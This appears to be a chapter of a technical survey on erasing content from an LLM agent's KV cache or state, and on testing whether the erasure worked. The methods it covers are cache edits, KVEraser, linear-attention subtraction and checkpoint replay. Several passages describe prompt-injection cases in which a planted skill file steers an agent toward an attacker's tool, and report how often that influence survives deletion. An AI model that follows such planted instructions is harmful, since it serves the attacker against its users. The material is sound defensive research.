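### Questions designed to bring it out

An instruction to forget mostly stops an agent from mentioning the content, so a useful test has to distinguish an agent that is withholding the content from one that no longer has it. One way is to ask repeatedly in different forms. Yao and colleagues used six elicitation probes. One was an ordinary task, and another asked for the target directly. The others told the agent to think aloud, list what it knew, complete a sentence that led up to the target, or say what it had been told to forget. The listing and thinking probes sometimes worked when the direct question failed, which helps explain why the six together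 succeeded in every episode.

The software has to copy the agent's state before each probe, so that every question starts from the same state and none gives hints to the next. Repeating a question also helps, because a model that samples its output may omit the target from one answer and include it in the next. On ToolSandbox, Yao and colleagues drew five answers from each instructed agent, and at least one contained the target in 70% of episodes.

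If a probe recovers content that the agent could not have guessed, the content is still there. Failing to recover it is much weaker evidence that it is gone. In Li and Wang's *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, models that had just written at length about one item in their context became worse at recalling related items. Recall fell by 11.2 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 24.9 for one with 72 billion. A tester might have concluded that the items were gone, but asking the models to list every item by name reversed the loss.

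Probes also miss influence that the agent cannot or does not put into words. The preference test with the two similar providers can detect some of it. Agents told to forget the revoked preference still avoided the provider in 100% of episodes, the same rate as agents not told to forget. The twin avoided it in 32%. A test that only searched the agents' answers for the revoked reason would have passed all of those told to forget.

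The preference test covers less than its result might suggest, because it measures only one choice, which the researchers had designed to depend on the target. An operator testing for the influence of the medical sentence would have to guess that it affects the choice of hotel, and might never think to test restaurants.

### What the twin would score

Interpreting the result requires the twin's 32% as a baseline, because models have preferences of their own, such as for a brand name or for whichever option comes first. The only way to measure the combined effect of these preferences is to run an agent that never received the target. If we instead assumed that an uninfluenced agent picks each of two similar providers half the time, an agent that avoided one provider in 50% of episodes would look uninfluenced despite being 18 points away from the twin, and the twin itself would look biased.

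Elicitation probes need the same baseline, called a measured floor. If a probe asks the travel agent to complete the sentence "The traveller suffers from", even the twin may say "diabetes" because diabetes is common. If six probes each have an independent 2% chance of producing the target answer by luck, at least one will do so in 11.4% of clean cases. Adding probes makes the test more sensitive but also makes false alarms more likely. This is why Yao and colleagues discarded any probe that gave a positive result on the twin. Another option is to subtract the twin's rate, but then a single positive result would no longer prove anything about a single agent.

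The twin used for the floor must not have received the instruction either. Otherwise the test measures only what the target adds to an agent that already knows it has to ignore something, as in the second row of the table on reminders. That comparison is useful for finding out why an instruction failed, but an instruction can pass it and still leave the agent further from the uninstructed twin than it was before the instruction.

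### No significant difference

Even if a repaired agent does no worse than the twin on all these tests, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the content has been removed. A significance test assumes that the two agents are the same and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. With too little data, even a real difference is unlikely to be detected, so a bad repair can pass as easily as a good one.

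In the compliance experiment, with the warning in place, the wrong label changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by an estimated 0.00 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0 to +4.6 points. The label may therefore have been harmless, or it may have lowered the judge's accuracy by as much as five points.

Equivalence testing turns the burden of proof around. The tester first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would be acceptable, and then assumes that the true difference is at least that large:

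$$H_0: \; |p_{\text{repaired}} - p_{\text{twin}}| \ge \delta$$

The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), rejects this only if the data rule out a difference of $\delta$ or more in either direction. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. With too little data, the interval is too wide to fit in that range, so the repair does not pass.

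A small test can't rule out a sizeable difference between the repaired agent and the twin. Suppose each agent makes 60 choices, as in the preference experiment, and assume for simplicity that the choices are independent. Even if both avoid the provider 32% of the time, the 90% interval for the difference between their rates extends about 14 points on either side of zero. Keeping the interval within 2 points of zero would take nearly 3,000 choices per agent, and would still require the observed rates to match. Finding no leaks is also inconclusive, because an agent that leaks in none of 30 episodes may have a true leak rate of up to 11.6%, the upper end of a 95% interval.

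Yao and colleagues ran their replayed agents, which had repeated the later steps without the target, with different random seeds from the twin's. Two runs of the twin also differ when their seeds do, so they used that difference as the baseline. On four measures of distance, the test did not detect that the replayed agents were any further from the twin than two runs of the twin were from each other. The same test did distinguish agents rebuilt from a redacted transcript, so it can find a bad repair, but it might miss a slight one. Yao and colleagues state that a non-significant result does not prove equivalence, and they leave a formal equivalence test to future work.

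Someone also has to choose the margin, because statistics cannot set it. Two percentage points may not matter to one traveller, but across a company's 10,000 bookings a year they can shift 200, and anyone who sees all the bookings may notice the pattern. An operator can avoid choosing a margin by comparing the repaired agent with the twin under matched seeds, where a single differing token reveals a fault. This check makes sense only for methods meant to reproduce the twin's state, so it does not apply to methods that leave the target in the context and ask the model to ignore it.

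## Editing the cache instead of recomputing it

An instruction adds entries to the KV cache and leaves the old ones alone. To change the travel agent's state, the operator has to edit the cache or rebuild it. Rebuilding means processing every token after the target again, so the cost depends on how much text came after the target. To process $L$ tokens after a prefix of $|p|$ tokens, each attention head compares

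$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}(|p|+i) = L\,|p| + \tfrac{1}{2}L(L+1)$$

pairs of queries and keys. Suppose the target is 100 tokens long, with 2,000 tokens before it and 30,000 after. Rebuilding the suffix takes about 510 million comparisons per head in every layer, while processing 100 tokens in the target's place takes about 205,000. Cache edits try to stay near the second number by keeping most or all of the suffix's entries, even though the model computed those entries while it could attend to the target.

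### Deleting the entries and closing the gap

The simplest edit deletes the target's keys and values and moves the later text forward to fill the gap, which means rotating the cached keys to their new positions. If $R(i)$ is the rotation that marks position $i$, one more turn moves a key forward by $n$ places, because rotations add up:

$$R(-n)\,R(i)\,k = R(i-n)\,k$$

The whole edit takes one small multiplication per cached key and no pass through the model.

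*Leyline* (Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler, 2026) turns this edit into a command that an agent's software can send to the server. The command specifies a span of text, its replacement and a mode. In one test, the software replaced the calculation 25+9=34 in a prompt with a short note that something had been truncated. A model that processed the shortened prompt from scratch gave the result as 0, while the model with the edited cache answered 34, as it had with the original prompt.

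Ma and colleagues intended this result. Their default mode corrects positions but keeps whatever the later text absorbed from the deleted span, because they want to avoid recomputing that text. In a random series of edits on one model, there were 30 for which the model answered differently after reading the original text than after reading the shortened text. With the edited cache, its answer matched the original-text answer in 25 of those cases and the shortened-text answer in none. A second mode, FORGET, is meant for redaction and recomputes everything after the edit. A log entry that records a deletion therefore doesn't show whether the deleted text could still influence the model unless it also records the mode.

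Li and colleagues tested the same edit as a baseline for KVEraser. In a long text, they hid two sentences that gave different "magic numbers" for the same key, erased the earlier sentence after prefill, and asked the model for the number. With Llama-3.1-8B, deleting and shifting produced the right answer in at most 3% of cases at any text length. In its wrong answers, the model often gave the retained number together with others that appeared in neither sentence. The low score therefore suggests a damaged cache more than a leak, though accuracy alone would not distinguish the two.

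### Appending a correction

The software can also leave the old entries in place and add a line at the end of the context. Li's experiments changed one field in a prompt, which left the old decision stored in later tokens. The added line, which Li calls an erratum, gives the field's new value with a note that it overrides any earlier value and conclusion. Refreshing the field's own entries had failed when the model answered without written reasoning, but with the erratum the model reached the correct decision with a probability of 1.00. The edit took 114 milliseconds on Llama-3.1-8B. Because nothing earlier changes, the server can keep reusing its cache. In a serving benchmark, the server found 98.5% of the prefix in its cache, compared with 1% when the changed field invalidated everything after it.

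Once the line contained the new value, stronger wording didn't help. Adding an explicit override made no difference, and telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the probability of the right decision to 0.81.

An erratum suits a fact that has changed, such as a pending order that has since shipped, because an agent that had read only the new status would also know it. The medical sentence has no new value to replace it with. "The traveller has no medical condition" may be false, and the twin never read such a statement. A vaguer line, such as "no health information is available", still reveals that the subject came up.

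### Recomputing a small part of the suffix

If influence is concentrated in a few later tokens, recomputing only those might be enough. Li tried this and found it unreliable. Recomputing about four tokens was enough in an 8-billion-parameter model, but more than 64 were needed in a model half that size. Mao and colleagues found that recomputed tokens can pick up the old fact again from neighbouring tokens that were not recomputed.

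Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, recompute whole passages instead. The user sets a budget, say 2% of the suffix, and the software spends it on the passages that look most relevant to the next question. It first deletes the target and corrects the positions, then gives every suffix token $s_i$ a score based on the question's tokens $q_j$:

$$r_i = \max_j \cos\big(E(s_i), E(q_j)\big) + 0.25 \cdot \mathbf{1}[s_i \in q]$$

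$E$ is the model's table of input vectors, one per token of the vocabulary, so scoring takes no pass through the model. The last term is a bonus for words that also occur in the question. The software then splits the suffix at message, paragraph and sentence boundaries into units of roughly 8 to 128 tokens, and ranks each unit by the average of its four best scores. It selects units in rank order until the budget runs out, cutting the last one to fit, and recomputes their tokens through every layer. The other entries keep their old vectors, and the model can still attend to them.

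Yu and colleagues tested this with five models on 96 cases of the magic-number task, with contexts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

| Model | Nothing recomputed | 2%, chosen for the question | 2%, chosen at random | Whole suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 89.6% | 2.1% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.5% | 95.8% | 16.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0% | 90.6% | 2.1% | 100% |
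| GLM-4.5-Air | 11.5% | 100% | 18.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 68.8% | 97.9% | 78.1% | 97.9% |

Grouping the tokens matters a great deal in some models. Qwen3-8B got 75.0% right when the software used its 2% on the best single stretch of text, but only 7.3% when it used the same 2% on the individual tokens with the highest scores.

In the column for random passages, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose roughly in step with the share of the suffix that the software recomputed, from 28% when it recomputed 20% to 49% at 40% and 80% at 80%. This is what one would expect if the model answered correctly only when the random choice happened to include the relevant passage. Much the same problem arises when a second question is about a passage that the first repair skipped, because the relevant passage has not been recomputed.

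Suppose the travel agent's next job is the airport transfer. The software refreshes the cache entries for passages about airports and drivers and leaves those for the hotel descriptions unchanged. If the traveller then asks for a different hotel, the agent draws on entries computed while the medical sentence was in its context. The software could run another repair for each new request, but by then the cache also contains the agent's reply about the transfer, which was generated using unrepaired entries. The experiments used one question per repair, so they did not measure how such errors build up over a long task.

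Even the refreshed passages are not clean. Yu and colleagues bound the error that remains in the attention output $o_i$ of a refreshed token. If the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ match those of a clean run, whose output is $o_i^{*}$, the bound is

$$\|o_i - o_i^{*}\| \le \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, \|\Delta v_j\|$$

where $\Delta v_j$ is the error left in the value of an earlier token $j$. A refreshed token that gives 30% of its attention to stale entries can therefore take over 30% of their average error.

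For ordinary questions the differences are small. Yu and colleagues added an irrelevant passage to the documents for 400 questions, testing three positions for each, and then deleted it. Llama-3.3-70B answered 54.7% of these 1,200 cases correctly after deletion and shifting alone, 56.9% after a 5% repair and 57.0% after processing the clean document from scratch. The difference between the last two figures has a 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to +0.4 points, which rules out a large loss of accuracy. The repair also cut the average time to an answer from 0.77 to 0.54 seconds. However, individual answers can change even when average accuracy does not. Compared with deletion and shifting, the 5% repair corrected the answer in 3.5% of the cases and turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 1.25%.

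### Replacing the target with a learned block

KVEraser keeps every suffix entry as it is and puts a learned block of keys and values in the target's place. The block is as long as the target, so no later token has to move. With the prefix $p$, the target $e$ and the suffix $s$, the edited cache is

$$\widehat{KV} = KV_p \oplus KV^{\text{steer}} \oplus KV_s$$

where $\oplus$ joins the parts in order. The block has to offset the influence that still reaches the next output through the suffix. For a new token $i$, let $w_{ij}v_j$ be what suffix token $j$ contributes from the edited cache, and $\tilde w_{ij}\tilde v_j$ what it would contribute in a cache that had never held the target. The block should supply the difference:

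$$\sum_{j \in e} \hat w_{ij}\hat v_j \;\approx\; \sum_{j \in s}\big(\tilde w_{ij}\tilde v_j - w_{ij}v_j\big)$$

In the earlier two-layer example, the word "hotels" passed 0.1 to a new token that should have received 0. A block with a value of −1 and an attention weight of 0.1 would cancel this. If another question makes the new token give "hotels" a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the error becomes 0.16, and the block cancels it only if its own weight also rises to 0.16. A block of a hundred entries would have to match such changes across thousands of suffix entries, whatever the agent reads next. Li and colleagues treat the equation as an intuition and train the block on the answers it leads to.

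To produce the block, the software runs the model over the target's text again with a LoRA adapter switched on. The adapter is an add-on with about 0.6% as many parameters as the model, and it is the only part that training changes. The inputs are the prefix's cache and the target, so the number of comparisons is of order $|e|(|p|+|e|)$, compared with $|s|(|p|+|s|)$ for recomputing the suffix, where $|p|$, $|e|$ and $|s|$ are the lengths of the prefix, target and suffix.

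Leaving the suffix out saves the work of processing it, but generally rules out an exact result. The block is the same whatever text followed the target, but the error it has to cancel depends on that text. Giving the eraser more information did not improve accuracy, however. In a version that trained all the parameters, average accuracy on question answering was 87.9% without the extra information, 84.4% when the eraser also received part of the suffix, and 87.1% when it received the question.

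The training objective compares the model with its twin directly. For a question $u$, let $a_1, \dots, a_N$ be the answer that the model generates from a prompt without the target. Training adjusts the adapter's parameters $\phi$, and leaves the model's own parameters $\theta$ fixed, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\big(a_t \mid \widehat{KV}_\phi,\, u,\, a_{<t}\big)$$

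This makes the twin's answer as likely as possible from the edited cache. It works only for the questions in the training data and similar ones, so the choice of training tasks matters.

The first of two training stages uses 80,000 examples made from Wikipedia. The researchers search Wikipedia for a 100-token passage that resembles a long article, insert it into that article, and ask for the text just before or after a unique phrase. If the phrase borders the inserted passage, the answer is on the other side of the passage, so the model must behave as if the passage were not there. If the phrase is elsewhere, the model can answer only if the edit has left the rest of the article readable. This prevents the adapter from succeeding by damaging the cache around the inserted passage.

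The second stage uses about 11,500 examples of three tasks: the magic-number task, answering questions about long documents that contain a misleading passage, and choosing a tool after reading a skill file with instructions to pick the wrong one. For the last two, Li and colleagues kept only examples in which the unwanted text had changed a correct answer into a wrong one, so the adapter trained on content known to influence the model's answers.

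On new magic-number examples, Qwen3-8B with KVEraser did about as well as with full recomputation at every length from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The total time for the edit, question and answer was 29.6% longer at 32,000 tokens than at 1,000, while full recomputation took 17.6 times as long. KVEraser also passed a simple elicitation probe, since the question in this task asks for the number that the edit is meant to remove.

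It did less well on datasets it was not trained on. The next table shows the number of errors in 822 questions and 100 tool choices. The numbers in brackets are the errors that came from the erased text, meaning answers taken from the misleading passage or choices of the attacker's tool.

| Method | Wrong answers (of 822) | Wrong tools (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete and shift | 329 (168) | 72 (53) |
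| Tell the model to ignore it | 625 (388) | 38 (38) |
| Recompute the 15% of the suffix after the target | 165 (60) | 58 (44) |
| Recompute the 15% nearest the question | 325 (168) | 45 (36) |
| KVEraser | 94 (46) | 14 (14) |

Full recomputation had the fewest errors on every dataset, but took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long as KVEraser on the questions and 10.7 times as long on the tool choices. In the first row, the model still chose the attacker's tool in 53 of 100 cases after the software had deleted the malicious file's own entries. The tool descriptions and the task history came after the file, so the model had processed both with the attacker's instructions in its context.

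KVEraser reduces this number to 14, a large improvement but still too many for a defence, because an attacker who can plant the same text in many places needs only one success. All 14 wrong choices were the ones the attacker wanted, so the remaining errors are not random noise from a slightly damaged cache.

Li and colleagues' method requires the target passage to be located first. They erased one continuous passage per context, so the method is untested on targets that are repeated or scattered, and on contexts of more than 32,000 tokens. Longer targets seem to be a smaller problem. Accuracy on a set of questions fell only from 80.4% to 77.8% when the erased passage grew from 100 tokens, the longest in training, to 1,000.

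Removing a secret this way poses a further problem because the software computes the block from the target's text. An operator who wanted no trace of the diagnosis would have replaced the original vectors with new ones that are also derived from it.

### When subtraction is exact

These edits are approximate because the target's influence is mixed into entries that also contain other things. In one kind of layer the influence remains separate, and simple arithmetic removes it. Linear attention drops the softmax and keeps a single matrix in place of a growing cache. In the basic form, which *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes, each token multiplies its key by its value and adds the product to the matrix, and later tokens read the matrix by multiplying it with their queries. After $T$ tokens the state is a plain sum:

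$$S_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} k_j v_j^\top$$

If the target occupies positions $m$ to $n$, removing it takes one subtraction:

$$S_T - \sum_{j=m}^{n} k_j v_j^\top = \sum_{j<m} k_j v_j^\top + \sum_{j>n} k_j v_j^\top$$

Suppose three tokens have keys (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) and values 3, 2 and 1. The state is the sum of each value times its key, which is (5, 3). Subtracting the second token's 2 × (1, 1) leaves (3, 1), the state the other two would have produced alone. The operator can do this with only the target's text, by recomputing its keys and values. Apart from rounding, the result is the twin's state if the other tokens have the same keys and values in both runs. They do in a first layer without position encoding, because each key and value there depends only on its own token.

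Fountzoulas (2026), in *Kathleen Remembers*, shows that this works in a small model. The model processes text byte by byte and has an additive store whose keys come from fixed random vectors and the last seven bytes of text. With five facts in the store, subtracting one lowered the model's recall of it from 82.5% to 4.3%, where guessing gives 3.8%. Recall of the other four was 84.1%. But the subtraction does not change a second, fading state elsewhere in the model, which summarises everything the model has read.

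Exact subtraction requires later tokens to have the same keys and values in both runs.

From the second layer up they do not, just as in an ordinary KV cache. Writing $\tilde k_j$ and $\tilde v_j$ for the twin's versions, the subtraction leaves an error of

$$\sum_{j>n}\big(k_j v_j^\top - \tilde k_j \tilde v_j^\top\big)$$

in each of those layers, now spread through a single matrix.

Most recent designs also let the state decay. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) describes the update $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$, where the factor $\alpha_t$ depends on the input. A target token with $\alpha_t = 0.9$ adds its own term and also shrinks the earlier state by 10%, and subtracting the term does not reverse that shrinkage.

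The gated delta rule, which *PACE* (2026) sets out, goes further. A token writes only the part of its value that the state does not already return for its key:

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + k_t u_t^\top, \qquad u_t = \beta_t\big(v_t - a_t S_{t-1}^\top k_t\big)$$

Suppose the target stores the value 5 under a key of length one, and a later token stores the same value under the same key. With $a_t = \beta_t = 1$, the later token writes 5 − 5 = 0, so subtracting the target's write would leave the state at 0. The twin's state is 5, because nothing was stored under that key when its later token wrote the whole value. Plain subtraction would therefore delete a fact the agent also learned from a legitimate source.

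A more careful correction still works in the first layer. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, write all these designs as $S_t = A_t(S_{t-1}) + B_t$, where $A_t$ is a linear operation and both $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the layer's input. If the suffix has the same inputs in both runs, the terms $B_t$ after the target cancel, and the twin's state $\tilde S_T$ differs from the agent's by

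$$S_T - \tilde S_T = \Phi\big(S_n - S_{m-1}\big), \qquad \Phi = A_T \circ \cdots \circ A_{n+1}$$

In the example with the repeated 5, $\Phi$ is zero, so the formula correctly subtracts nothing. An operator who had saved the states just before and just after the target could use the formula, but it requires combining the operations of every suffix token. It also fails from the second layer up, where $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the target.

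Text the agent generated affects even the first layer of the cache. The travel agent wrote part of the suffix, including the line "should stay close to medical care". The twin would have written something else, so the tokens would differ as well as their vectors.

### Models with a recurrent state

Many new models are hybrids that combine ordinary attention layers with recurrent ones such as these. The recurrent layers have no separate entries to delete, shift or replace, so none of the KV cache edits applies directly to them. According to *HiState* (2026), a saved recurrent state summarises a whole prefix, and software cannot cut it back to an earlier position.

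*Tandem* (2026) describes how this works in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally. When a new prompt shares only its beginning with the last one, the program cuts an attention-only model's cache where the prompts diverge. For a hybrid model, it has to restore the newest state saved at or before that point and reprocess any text between the two. An operator removing a target from a hybrid model therefore needs a state saved before the target arrived, or has to recompute from the beginning.

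Liu and colleagues report that a saved state for Qwen3.5-4B takes about 49 MiB, roughly 1,500 times as much as the cache entry for a single token. The serving program SGLang saves a state every 8,192 tokens by default. *ReplaySSM* (2026) stores an occasional state together with the inputs since then, so it can go back a few tokens with little overhead. *FrontierReplay* (2026) logs the inputs over a short stretch to rebuild an exact state at a chosen point.

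Liu and colleagues reconstruct the state at a given point instead of saving it. Their software replays only the most recent inputs, on the grounds that the effect of older ones has mostly faded. Across three models, this kept 91.4% to 100% of the quality of a full prefill. A state reconstructed just before a target would contain nothing of the target, since it uses only earlier inputs, but it would differ slightly from the twin's state. The model would still have to reprocess the suffix.

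An operator cannot rely on waiting for the target to fade. A contribution that decays by a factor of 0.99 per token shrinks to about 0.004% of its original size after 1,000 tokens, but the factor depends on the input and can stay close to one. The hybrid's attention layers also still hold the target's entries in full. OLMo-Hybrid-7B, the model with the 91.4%, needed a longer replay than the others, so its older inputs evidently still mattered.

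### What an edited cache is good for

Cache edits remove content only approximately. They suit cases such as removing an outdated passage from a set of search results, where the operator cares about the next answer and can describe in advance what a good one looks like. Yu and colleagues recommend them only for such cases. They write that a repaired cache "may retain deleted information in unrefreshed states", and that anyone removing confidential data needs a separately validated mechanism.

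The published tests of KVEraser and budgeted repair also cover only part of what an agent does, because they use tasks with a right answer. A choice between two equally good hotels has no right answer, and the medical sentence would be most likely to have an unnoticed effect on that kind of choice. An operator could measure the effect only by running the twin, which takes the computation that the edit was supposed to save.

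KVEraser leaves the cached vectors of later text unchanged, so a classifier can still recover anything from them that it could recover before the edit. In *MEMENTO*, a classifier read digits of a hidden passcode from the vectors of later text.

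## Recomputing from a clean checkpoint

Every edit to the cache leaves behind entries that the model computed while it could attend to the target. If the operator can restore the travel agent to its state at the end of turn 3, they don't need to repair those entries. The agent reruns turn 4 without the medical sentence and continues from there. Yao and colleagues call this selective replay and prove that, under three assumptions, it produces exactly the twin's state.

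### The turns that need no work

The proof begins with the part of the session that came before the target. If the target arrives at step $\tau$, the prefix-sharing lemma gives

$$R_t = R_t^{-z} \qquad \text{for all } t \le \tau - 1$$

Both agents start in the same state. At each step before the target, they apply the same function $F$ to the same state and the same observation, so their states still match after the step. The travel agent's state at turn 3 is therefore the same as its twin's, and there is no need to recompute it.

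In a model that uses only attention, this state is also easy to recover. Later tokens never change the cached entries of earlier ones, so the software can delete everything in the cache after turn 3. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) gives a similar argument for continuing from a stored cache. If the GPU's arithmetic is deterministic and the model always picks the most likely token, it generates the same output as it would after reading the cached text from scratch.

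A checkpoint therefore doesn't need a copy of the vectors. Yao and colleagues store a position in the text, a pointer to the cache, a list of what the prompt contained and an identifier for a snapshot of the tools' environment. This data took up at most 4.4 KB in their tests. Cropping doesn't work for recurrent layers, which need a saved state, or after compaction has replaced the old context with a summary. Yao and colleagues set a checkpoint before each compaction, but it helps only if the software has kept the old cache or the text needed to rebuild it.

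### The turns that cannot stay

While the agent works, the software records a provenance graph. Its nodes are artifacts such as prompt blocks, replies, plans, tool calls, results and summaries, and an edge runs from each artifact to any artifact made from it. Let $I_t(z)$ be the set of artifacts reachable from the target $z$ in the graph as of step $t$.

The taint lemma states two things about this set. It never shrinks, because the software adds nodes and edges but deletes none. And unless somebody can show which parts of the state each step used, the only artifacts that anyone can certify as independent of the target are those from before step $\tau$. Each step reads the whole state, so the graph contains the path

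$$z \to R_\tau \to R_{\tau+1} \to \dots \to R_T$$

and everything the agent produced along the way is reachable from $z$.

The lemma limits what anyone can certify, which may be much less than what is true. The medical sentence may have had no influence on the restaurant at turn 9, but a graph of what each step was able to read cannot show this. A low context attribution score doesn't prove independence either.

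### Joining the clean state to a new suffix

Selective replay starts from the state at $\tau-1$ and applies $F$ to cleaned observations $\tilde o_t$:

$$\tilde R_{\tau-1} = R_{\tau-1}, \qquad \tilde R_t = F(\tilde R_{t-1}, \tilde o_t) \quad \text{for } t \ge \tau$$

The splicing theorem says that the result $\tilde R_T$ equals the twin's state $R_T^{-z}$ if three assumptions hold:

- The model's output is deterministic, or the software fixes the random numbers.
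- Every cleaned observation is the one the twin would receive, so $\tilde o_t = o_t^{-z}$.
- The agent has had no irreversible effect on the outside world since step $\tau$, so the software can restore the tools' environment from a snapshot.

The proof is another induction. The replayed state matches the twin's at $\tau-1$ by the prefix-sharing lemma. If it matches at $t-1$, then

$$\tilde R_t = F(\tilde R_{t-1}, \tilde o_t) = F(R_{t-1}^{-z}, o_t^{-z}) = R_t^{-z}$$

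Without deterministic output, $F$ would have several possible results and the equation would make no sense.

For the travel agent, $T = 10$ and $\tau = 4$, so replay takes $10 - 4 + 1 = 7$ transitions, while a restart takes 10. This assumes the hotel booking at turn 7 was a provisional hold in a system the operator can reset. A real booking violates the third assumption, so the theorem no longer applies.

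The proof would hold for any program whose steps can be rerun, not just a transformer, so for a real agent the difficulty is entirely in meeting the assumptions.

Tools complicate the second one. Suppose the replayed agent chooses the hotel by the station and then asks for a transfer quote. The formal twin would still receive the logged quote for the hotel near the hospital. The software of Yao and colleagues can instead rerun read-only tools from the snapshot, so the agent gets a quote for the hotel it chose. The same induction works for this version if the state includes the tools' environment, because the state then determines the tool's answer. The agent ends up equal to a slightly different twin that received answers to its own questions, and for most purposes this twin is the better one to match.

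### What the agent reads again and what it writes again

To replay a step, the model has to regenerate only the agent's own text, one token after another. The software can feed it recorded text from outside in one pass, as in any prefill, which is much faster. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, put the difference in efficiency at typically one to two orders of magnitude.

| Turn | The agent reads again | The agent writes again |
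|---|---|---|
| 4 | The traveller's profile, without the medical sentence | Its reply and next step |
| 6 | Any new message or tool result | The summary of the trip so far |
| 7 | The list of hotels | The choice of hotel and the booking request |
| 8 to 10 | Transfer quotes and restaurant listings, fetched anew if the hotel has changed | The transfer, the restaurant and the itinerary |

Li and colleagues, who built KVEraser, describe exact erasing as recomputing the cache over the old text with the sentence left out. This is correct when the suffix is a given document, but the travel agent wrote part of its suffix itself. Recomputing the cache over the old summary would give clean vectors for the words "should stay close to medical care", which the twin might never have written.

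Yao and colleagues tested a baseline that deleted the source of the target but kept the text the agent had derived from it. The target still leaked in 84%, 94% and 39% of episodes in the three test suites. Agents rebuilt from a transcript with the target's words blacked out leaked nothing, but their next tool calls differed from the twin's about as much as when nothing was removed.

Redacting words works only if somebody knows which words to look for. In the test with the revoked preference, agents rebuilt from a redacted transcript avoided the unwanted provider every time, because their notes paraphrased the preference. When the researchers added that provider's name to the list of words to redact, the avoidance rate fell to 35%, close to the twin's 32%. An operator would rarely know in advance how the agent had rephrased a medical condition.

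### From a request to a repaired agent

The procedure starts with a request that names the target and the artifact in which it arrived. The request can come from a person or from a detector that has flagged a tool result. Each node in the provenance graph records an identifier, a type, its parents and sources, its position in the text, its turn, and whether any outside effect is final. The software uses the graph to find the step at which the target first entered the prompt and everything reachable from that step. It then picks the latest checkpoint before that step, crops the cache and loads the matching snapshot of the environment. For each later step, it removes the target from the observation, handles any tool calls and runs $F$ again.

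Tools that only read can run again or return their recorded results. Tools that change something run in shadow, without real effect, and the software compares call identifiers so that no action happens twice. But *ACRFence* (2026) found in experiments that restored agents inevitably make different tool calls from before, and this comparison can miss the duplicates.

Starting the replay too early repeats some turns unnecessarily but still gives an exact result, while starting too late leaves the target in the restored state. An operator who is unsure whether the personnel office's note first appeared at turn 2 or turn 4 should therefore go back to turn 1. Yao and colleagues confirmed that nothing leaked and no action changed when the only checkpoint was at the start of the session.

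The cleaning step in the pseudocode removes the target from every later observation, but the twin still reads anything the traveller says about the condition at turn 8. Deleting every mention of the condition would break the second assumption, so the software has to use the recorded sources to tell the personnel office's note from the traveller's own words.

Going back to a checkpoint does not by itself remove the influence of what an agent has read. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and environment, but the agent keeps a note, written before the restore, on what it learned from the abandoned attempt. The note helps the agent recover from a failed approach, but it could also bring the medical condition back into the restored state. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) uses replay to find faults in multi-agent systems, and its guarantee requires much the same conditions, namely deterministic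 transitions and a restored outside state.

### The limits of the lower bound

Yao and colleagues also prove that no exact method of a certain kind can do better. They consider operators that may read the stored states, observations and records of the real run, or call $F$ to advance a state, but do nothing else. In the worst case, any such operator that always reaches the twin's state needs at least

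$$T - \tau + 1$$

calls to $F$. In the worst case the twin's states from step $\tau$ on all differ from the real agent's, so none of them is in storage. The last usable state is $R_{\tau-1}$, and each call produces one more state of the twin. Compared with a restart, replay therefore saves a factor of $T/(T-\tau+1)$, which is 10/7 or about 1.4 for the travel agent.

In some sessions, the replay may reach the same state as the original run. Suppose the software compacts the context at turn 6 and continues from the summary alone. If the replayed summary matches the original word for word, everything the agent carries forward may also be the same. The operator could then stop the replay after three transitions and use the stored final state. Models with windowed attention in every layer can also lose all trace of a target after enough further text, as long as nothing written in between depended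 on it.

The bound also treats $F$ as a black box, so it doesn't cover an operator that can work with individual layers. In the first layer of some linear-attention models, a simple formula does recover the twin's state. Nobody has shown how to do this for a whole transformer, but the bound doesn't rule it out. The bound also doesn't cover approximate edits such as KVEraser, or an operator that has run a second agent without the suspicious content from the start. The second agent would be ready when the request came, but it would have used the same computation earlier.

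Transitions also take different amounts of computation. One may consist of reading a short message and another of writing a long report. Even when the model only reads text, attention takes more work for later tokens. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving*, model the work of recomputing a stretch of text as this attention work plus a fixed amount per token. If the travel agent's ten turns are equally long, replaying only the last seven skips 30% of the fixed work but only 9% of the attention work.

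### What the replay experiments measured

To test their method, Yao and colleagues built 280 episodes from the suites LongMemEval, ToolSandbox and AgentDojo. Each has a clean opening, a step at which the target arrives in a memory entry or a tool result, and at least one later turn in which the agent works it into an answer and sometimes also into a summary or plan. For the reference, the researchers ran the same script without the target. They compared replay with nine baselines, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. These are some of the results:

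| Method | Episodes in which the target leaked | Distance from the twin's actions | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the entry in long-term memory | 86–100% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the source, keep derived text | 39–94% | 0.33 | 200 |
| Rebuild from a redacted transcript | 0% | 0.39 | 220 |
| Restart without the target | 0% | 0 | 1,235 |
| Restart, with ordinary prefix caching | 0% | 0 | 202 |
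| Selective replay | 0% | 0 | 133 |

Deleting the memory entry gave exactly the same figures as removing nothing. Replayed agents also revealed nothing under any of the six elicitation probes, and in the preference test they avoided the provider exactly as often as the twin did. The theorem predicts all this, as well as the identical output in the 450 matched-seed draws, so the experiment mainly tests the software, which could have missed an artifact or cropped the cache in the wrong place.

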